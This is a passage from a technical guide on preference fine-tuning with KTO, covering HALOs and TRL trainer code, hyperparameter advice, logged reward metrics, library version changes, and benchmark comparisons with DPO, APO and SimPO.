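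Estimating z0 from the mismatched pairs requires an extra pass through the model. The researchers say that a developer can skip this and set z0 to zero if the SFT model is the reference model and was trained on the same data that KTO treats as desirable. The estimate then soon approaches zero. The company ran SFT on UltraFeedback, so it should keep the estimate.

### Settings and a warning sign

With the learning rate of 5e-6, the researchers recommend the AdamW optimizer and a batch size between 8 and 128. They suggest a beta between 0.01 and 0.10 for larger models that have already had SFT, and between 0.10 and 1.00 for smaller models that go straight to KTO. These ranges aren't strict either. Liu and colleagues used a beta of 0.25 in their 2025 experiments with Llama-3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned.

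The loss-design tests described earlier used Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback with each of several losses. TydiQA is a test of question answering in many languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
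| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's log-logistic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, but did worse than both DPO and SFT on TydiQA. With the log-logistic curve, the model keeps learning from hard examples, and switching to it erased most of KTO's lead. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test on 200 questions. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. KTO's lead over DPO is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 4-point loss from removing the reference point z0 could be noise.

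Raising lambda_D, the weight on good examples, from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 45.4. The weighted ratio of good to bad examples was still within the recommended range, because UltraFeedback gives equal numbers of each.

During training, the implied rewards of desirable outputs should rise and those of undesirable outputs should fall. The trainer reports both averages. If both are falling, the model is becoming less likely to write the good answers than it was at the start. The overall loss can still go down when this happens, if the rewards of the bad answers are falling fast enough. The problem is more likely with the company's data if lambda_D stays at 1, because good and bad answers to customers share much of their wording, and making 10,000 bad answers less likely can make the good ones less likely too.

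### Adding a new loss

A new loss usually needs only a new trainer, which inherits everything except the loss from `UnpairedPreferenceTrainer` or, for pairs, `PairedPreferenceTrainer`. *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* demonstrates this with a "dummy" version of KTO. With shorter variable names, it looks like this:

```
class DummyKTOTrainer(UnpairedPreferenceTrainer):
    def loss(self, pol_good, pol_bad, ref_good, ref_bad):
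        beta = self.config.loss.beta
        r_good, r_bad = pol_good - ref_good, pol_bad - ref_bad
        z_good = r_good.mean().clamp(min=0)
        z_bad = r_bad.mean().clamp(min=0)
        losses = torch.cat((1 - F.sigmoid(beta * (r_good - z_good)),
                            1 - F.sigmoid(beta * (z_bad - r_bad))), 0)
        return losses, beta * r_good.detach(), beta * r_bad.detach()
```

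The loss function takes log probabilities under the trained model and the reference model, and subtracting the second from the first gives the implied rewards. The user then adds a small file to `config/loss` with the loss's name, beta, trainer and dataloader. After that, the user can select the loss with `loss=dummy-kto` on the command line.

The dummy trainer is not suitable for training a real model. It has no weights for good and bad examples, and it compares the implied rewards of good outputs with their own average and those of bad outputs with theirs. It also lets the gradient flow through these averages. As long as the average for good outputs is above zero, raising all their implied rewards equally doesn't change the loss. The real trainer uses the mismatched pairs, treats z0 as fixed, and handles batches that contain only good or only bad examples.

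### Evaluating the model

The revised code can sample answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, and a judge model then compares these answers with the baseline answers. This requires an OpenAI key. The installation also includes LMEval, a collection of benchmarks such as GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. The original code's scripts instead run the GPT-4 comparison used for the Archangel win rates, so AlpacaEval win rates are not comparable with those.

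Neither test would measure whether the company's customers get better answers. To check that, the company should hold back some of its own prompts from training and have staff compare the model's answers to them before and after KTO.

### Sampling, labeling and retraining

The revised code can also use a model's answers as new training data. One script samples answers, another scores them with a reward model and writes a new feedback file, and the user then trains again. HALOs trains reward models with `BradleyTerryTrainer`, which learns from preference pairs. Without pairs, the company would need someone else's reward model or more labels from its staff.

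The example in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* reuses the answers sampled for AlpacaEval as training data. A model retrained on them has been trained on the test prompts, so its next AlpacaEval score would be unreliable. For a real run, it is better to sample from other prompts.

Liu and colleagues used a fork of HALOs for this kind of online training, in which a model learns from its own recent outputs. In each round, Llama-3 8B Instruct wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts. A reward model scored them, and the researchers kept the best and worst answer to each prompt unless their scores were almost equal. For KTO, they split these pairs into single labeled examples. They report that splitting pairs worked better than labeling answers good or bad by a score threshold, which gives the naive conversion some support when the pairs are extreme. The next round started from the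 newly trained model, which also became the reference model.

The "humanline" method is meant to give the same benefit with fixed data. Before each update, the code copies the trained model's current weights into the reference model, so the reference model is always one step behind. The code also limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48. Because the reference model keeps changing, its probabilities can't be stored in advance, and beta no longer ties the trained model to its starting point.

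The researchers compared the KTO variants on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| KTO variant | Win rate corrected for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 17.40 | 14.13 |
| Fixed data, humanline | 22.19 | 14.70 |
| Online | 22.45 | 19.47 |
| Online, humanline | 22.79 | 18.78 |

Humanline KTO on fixed data matches online KTO when win rates are corrected for length, but its uncorrected win rate is barely higher than ordinary KTO's. Humanline KTO's answers were about 15% shorter, so the result depends heavily on how well the correction works. Humanline also raised DPO's uncorrected win rate on fixed data, from 16.07 to 20.18.

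Liu and colleagues also tested humanline on math problems, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They ran those experiments in a fork of Open-R1, which builds on TRL, rather than in HALOs. Updating the reference model at every step made training collapse in these experiments, so they had to wait 12 to 24 steps between updates.

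## Training with KTO in TRL and its use by others

A developer who doesn't need to change the loss can also run KTO in TRL, Hugging Face's open library for training language models after pretraining. TRL works directly with Hugging Face's models and datasets, and several other training tools build on it. KTO has moved around within the library, which matters when reading older results or running older scripts.

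### From a loss option to a regular trainer

TRL first offered KTO in version 0.7.5, in December 2023, about six weeks before the full paper appeared. That release added KTO to the DPO trainer as a loss option, along with IPO and cDPO. This version of KTO needed preference pairs, so it lacked the method's main attraction, the ability to learn from single labels. It also used a different reference point, comparing the preferred outputs in a batch with the average implied reward of the rejected ones, and vice versa.

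TRL 0.8.0 (*New Trainer*), released in March 2024, added a separate `KTOTrainer` that accepts single labels. Ethayarajh contributed four fixes to that release, and more fixes followed in *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*. A comparison that used TRL's KTO in early 2024 may therefore reflect bugs in the code as well as the merits of the method.

In late 2025, TRL version 0.26.0 moved KTO into `trl.experimental`, a part of the library where anything may change without notice. Hugging Face's *Releases* shows that the same version also moved the trainers for PPO, ORPO, CPO and several other methods, so KTO was not singled out.

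Hugging Face explained its reasoning the following March, in *TRL v1.0* (2026). Other projects had built directly on TRL, so renaming an argument or changing a default could break their software. Hugging Face wanted to promise stability for a small core of trainers while still adding new methods quickly. To join the core, a method needs either enough users to justify maintaining it or code that is easy to maintain. KTO was among the next candidates. Before promoting it, the developers wanted to reduce the differences between its code and that of the other trainers.

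A warning in Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* for version 1.5.1 described KTO's return as a "high-priority task" that depended on this rewrite, which Albert Villanova del Moral then did. KTO was still experimental in version 1.7.0, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, but Hugging Face's *Examples* for version 1.9.0 lists it as a regular trainer. KTO almost certainly returned in 1.8.0 or 1.9.0, because the only other release after 1.7.0 and before 1.9.0 was 1.7.1, a patch release, which normally contains only fixes. ORPO and CPO remained experimental.

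Scripts written while TRL's KTO trainer was experimental need to import it from `trl` instead of `trl.experimental.kto`. Scripts that read statistics such as `rewards/chosen_sum` also need updating, because the current trainer replaces these with averages such as `rewards/chosen`.

The 1.9.0 list describes the example script `bco.py` as running `KTOTrainer` with the loss from BCO, a related method. But the August 2026 documentation lists only two losses for `KTOTrainer`, neither of which is BCO, and BCO has its own experimental trainer.

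### A current run

Each training example has a prompt, a completion (the output) and a label, which is true for a desirable output and false for an undesirable one:

```
{"prompt": "The sky is", "completion": " blue.", "label": true}
```

For chat data, the prompt and completion are lists of messages, and the trainer applies the model's own chat format. Suppose the company with 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones wants to train Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on its eight GPUs. It could save this script as `train_kto.py`:

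```
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import KTOConfig, KTOTrainer

data = load_dataset("json", data_files="data/support.jsonl", split="train")
data = data.shuffle(seed=42)

args = KTOConfig(
    output_dir="support-kto",
    beta=0.1,
    learning_rate=1e-6,
    desirable_weight=10.0,
    per_device_train_batch_size=4,
    gradient_accumulation_steps=2,
    num_train_epochs=1,
    max_length=2048,
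)
trainer = KTOTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct", args=args, train_dataset=data
)
trainer.train()
```

The command `accelerate launch train_kto.py` starts the job on all the GPUs. If the user doesn't supply a reference model, the trainer uses the starting model.

The shuffle is needed because `KTOTrainer` reads the data in order. Before training, it builds mismatched pairs from neighboring examples to estimate the reference point, and a random order during training would break these pairs. If the file listed all the good answers first, the model would see whole batches of good answers and then only bad ones.

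The mismatched pairs also require each GPU to process more than one example at a time. Hugging Face recommends at least 4 per GPU and a total of 16 to 128 per update. Its own total is 64, because each of its eight GPUs processes two groups of 4. A single GPU could reach the same total by accumulating 64 groups of one, but then each group would have no other example to pair the prompt with.

The trainer also accepts preference pairs and splits them automatically. To control the order, a user can split them first with Hugging Face's `unpair_preference_dataset` function and then shuffle the result.

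By default, the trainer's `max_length` setting keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and output together. If the prompt is long, this may cut off most of the answer that the label refers to. For models that also take images, Hugging Face advises turning the limit off, because cutting the sequence can remove part of an image and cause an error.

Memory use can also be a problem, because the trainer loads a model named this way at four bytes per parameter and normally keeps the reference model in memory too. TRL has the same two remedies as HALOs. Setting `precompute_ref_log_probs=True` stores the reference model's probabilities in advance, and passing a LoRA configuration as `peft_config` turns on LoRA.

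For a first test without any code, Hugging Face's *TRL* describes a `trl kto` command, for which the user names a dataset, a model and an output folder:

```
trl kto --dataset_name trl-lib/kto-mix-14k \
    --output_dir kto-test \
    --model_name_or_path Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct
```

This command is a good way to check that the installation works, but it doesn't test how KTO handles ordinary customer feedback. Its dataset is a reformatted DPO dataset, according to Oumi, another open training platform, so the labels come from preference pairs.

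### Reading the logged rewards

TRL logs the average reward of the good outputs as `rewards/chosen` and that of the bad ones as `rewards/rejected`. Both are implied rewards multiplied by beta. At a beta of 0.1, a logged reward of 0.3 means an implied reward of 3, so the trained model is about 20 times as likely as the reference model to write that output. TRL logs the reference point as `kl` without multiplying it by beta, so the user has to multiply it by beta before comparing it with the rewards.

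Hugging Face treats a rising `rewards/margins`, the gap between the average rewards for good and bad outputs, as a sign of improvement, but this gap can also grow while both averages fall. If the good outputs average −0.5 and the bad ones −2.0, the margin is 1.5 even though both averages are negative. It therefore helps to check that `rewards/chosen` is also rising and to read some of the model's answers.

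### Which settings to try first

The advice for TRL differs from that in the KTO paper:

| Setting | TRL | KTO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Usually at most 1e-6 at a beta of 0.1 | 5e-6 for a model of about 8 billion parameters |
| Weighted ratio of good to bad examples | 1:1 to 4:3 | 1:1 to 3:2 |
| Examples per update | 16 to 128 | 8 to 128 |

The difference in learning rate matters most, because Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this setting affects results more than any other. The KTO paper recommends 5e-6, but TRL's default is 1e-6, and an older example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* used 5e-7.

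Hugging Face generally allows learning rates up to 5e-6, but advises lowering the rate along with beta. A plausible reason is that a smaller beta shrinks the gradient, but AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients and largely cancels that effect. The steps stay about the same size while the loss curve takes longer to flatten, so the model can drift further from where it started.

A sensible first run uses a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 1e-6 and a weighted ratio of 1:1. The user can then repeat the run at 5e-6 and compare the two models on prompts held back from training. The higher rate may well produce the better model, but it is also more likely to damage abilities that the feedback data doesn't cover, so the comparison should include some unrelated tasks. These rates are for training the whole model, and LoRA usually needs a higher one.

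The difference between the two ranges for the weights matters less. For the company's data, TRL's range limits `desirable_weight` to 13.3 instead of 15, and a starting value of 10 is within both ranges. Some users have trained on only good or only bad examples, and Hugging Face advises a conservative learning rate when all the examples are bad.

### When to use TRL and when to use HALOs

TRL is the better choice for most practical projects. It is actively developed, its regular trainers come with a promise of stability, and `KTOTrainer` supports images and examples where the model calls outside tools. The company in the example has no reason to use HALOs unless it wants to experiment with the method.

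HALOs is the better choice for reproducing Archangel and for research on the losses. Its revised code includes the humanline method and the cycle of sampling, labeling and retraining. TRL has an option to update the reference model during training. With its default settings, this option blends 60% of the current model with 40% of the old reference model after 512 steps, whereas humanline replaces the reference model at every step.

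Users can add a new loss to either library, but comparing five new losses takes less work in HALOs. For TRL, Hugging Face recommends copying the behavior of an existing trainer and replacing its `compute_loss` method. That method has to work from the raw batch, whereas the loss function in HALOs receives log probabilities that are already computed. Hugging Face also deliberately keeps the DPO and KTO trainers separate, even though this duplicates code, so a change to one doesn't carry over to the other.

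### Contextual AI's later loss

Contextual AI continued this line of work with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). They were concerned that DPO only controls the difference between two outputs, so it can widen that difference while making both outputs less likely or both more likely. APO lets the developer choose whether each output should become more or less likely. D'Oosterlinck also added a version of APO for single labels to `KTOTrainer`.

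The version in `KTOTrainer`, `apo_zero_unpaired`, has a simple relationship to KTO. With r as the implied reward and equal weights, its loss is:

```
1 − σ(β·r)    if the output is desirable
σ(β·r)        if the output is undesirable
```

This is the KTO loss with the reference point fixed at zero, so it needs no mismatched pairs, and TRL's requirements for sequential data and more than one example per GPU don't apply. Hugging Face recommends it when the good examples are better than what the model already writes. If they are worse, raising their probability could make the model worse.

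In the 2024 paper, the best APO model improved on Llama-3 8B Instruct by 7.65 percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. Part of the gain came from the training data, for which a stronger model had revised Llama's answers, so each pair differed mainly in content quality. Hugging Face later used the paired version of APO to train SmolLM3, a small open model it released in 2025. That is evidence of interest in APO, but not of KTO's success with single labels.

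### Other tools and research

Several tools offer KTO without implementing it themselves. LLaMA-Factory, a popular program for fine-tuning models, runs KTO through TRL, according to Hugging Face's comparison of nine training libraries. Hugging Face reported that only TRL and LLaMA-Factory offered KTO, while three of the others offered DPO but not KTO. Unsloth and Axolotl, two more fine-tuning tools, also build on TRL's trainers.

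Ludwig, a tool for training models from configuration files, lists KTO as one of four preference-learning methods. Its users supply a prompt, a response and a true-or-false label, as TRL's users do. Such options show that developers thought KTO was worth supporting, but they don't show how many people train with it or whether it works well for them.

*MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual. The researchers found that a model often reaches the right fact in its written reasoning but leaves it out of the final answer. They adjusted the implied reward for separate segments of the reasoning, to encourage useful steps and discourage faulty ones. The trained models answered more questions correctly on four factual datasets. Ordinary KTO only marks a whole answer good or bad, so these gains don't show that it would have been enough.

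### How KTO did in independent comparisons

In *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods* (2024), an early test from Hugging Face, Rasul, Beeching and colleagues compared DPO, KTO and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that tries to reduce overfitting. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models at ten values of beta, from 0.01 to 0.9, and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with GPT-4 as the judge. The lowest beta was best with all three losses for one of the models, Zephyr, but the best beta for the other model depended on the loss.

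IPO did poorly in the first results because of an error in TRL, which summed a quantity it should have averaged. After the correction, IPO did about as well as DPO, and both beat KTO. The test is weak evidence about KTO as people use it now, because it used the early version of KTO for preference pairs, which has a different reference point.

In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), Saeidi, Verma and colleagues tested whether KTO, DPO and IPO need SFT first. On MT-Bench, KTO did about as well without SFT as with it, while DPO and IPO did worse without it. This fits what Ethayarajh and colleagues found with the larger Llama models in Archangel. The result is useful to developers who lack good example responses for SFT. However, MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so small differences on it are unreliable.

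The results in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) are harder for KTO to explain away. The researchers were promoting their own loss, SimPO, which needs no reference model, but they had no obvious stake in whether DPO or KTO came second. They trained four models with each method and tuned the settings separately. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Starting model | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
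|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1 | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3 8B after SFT | 18.2 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 33.1 | 44.7 |

KTO scored 2 to 7 points lower than DPO in every comparison. Tuning may explain some of this gap. The researchers tried learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6. That range covers what TRL recommends for a beta of 0.1, but its maximum is a fifth of the 5e-6 that the KTO paper recommends. These results don't show how KTO would have performed at that higher rate.

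Tuning may also have favored KTO in the original paper, where a similar Mistral model scored 7.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO and 12.5 with KTO. The setups differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but DPO's much better result in the later study suggests that it benefits more than KTO from careful tuning.

The data favored DPO as well. All four models learned from pairs, and for the two Instruct models the researchers built each pair from the best and worst of five answers, as ranked by a reward model. These preferences are fairly clean, and the KTO paper recommends DPO for such data. A developer with similar data should probably start with DPO or SimPO. The comparisons are much less informative for the company with 11,000 separately labeled answers, because none of them tested labels that people had given to single outputs.
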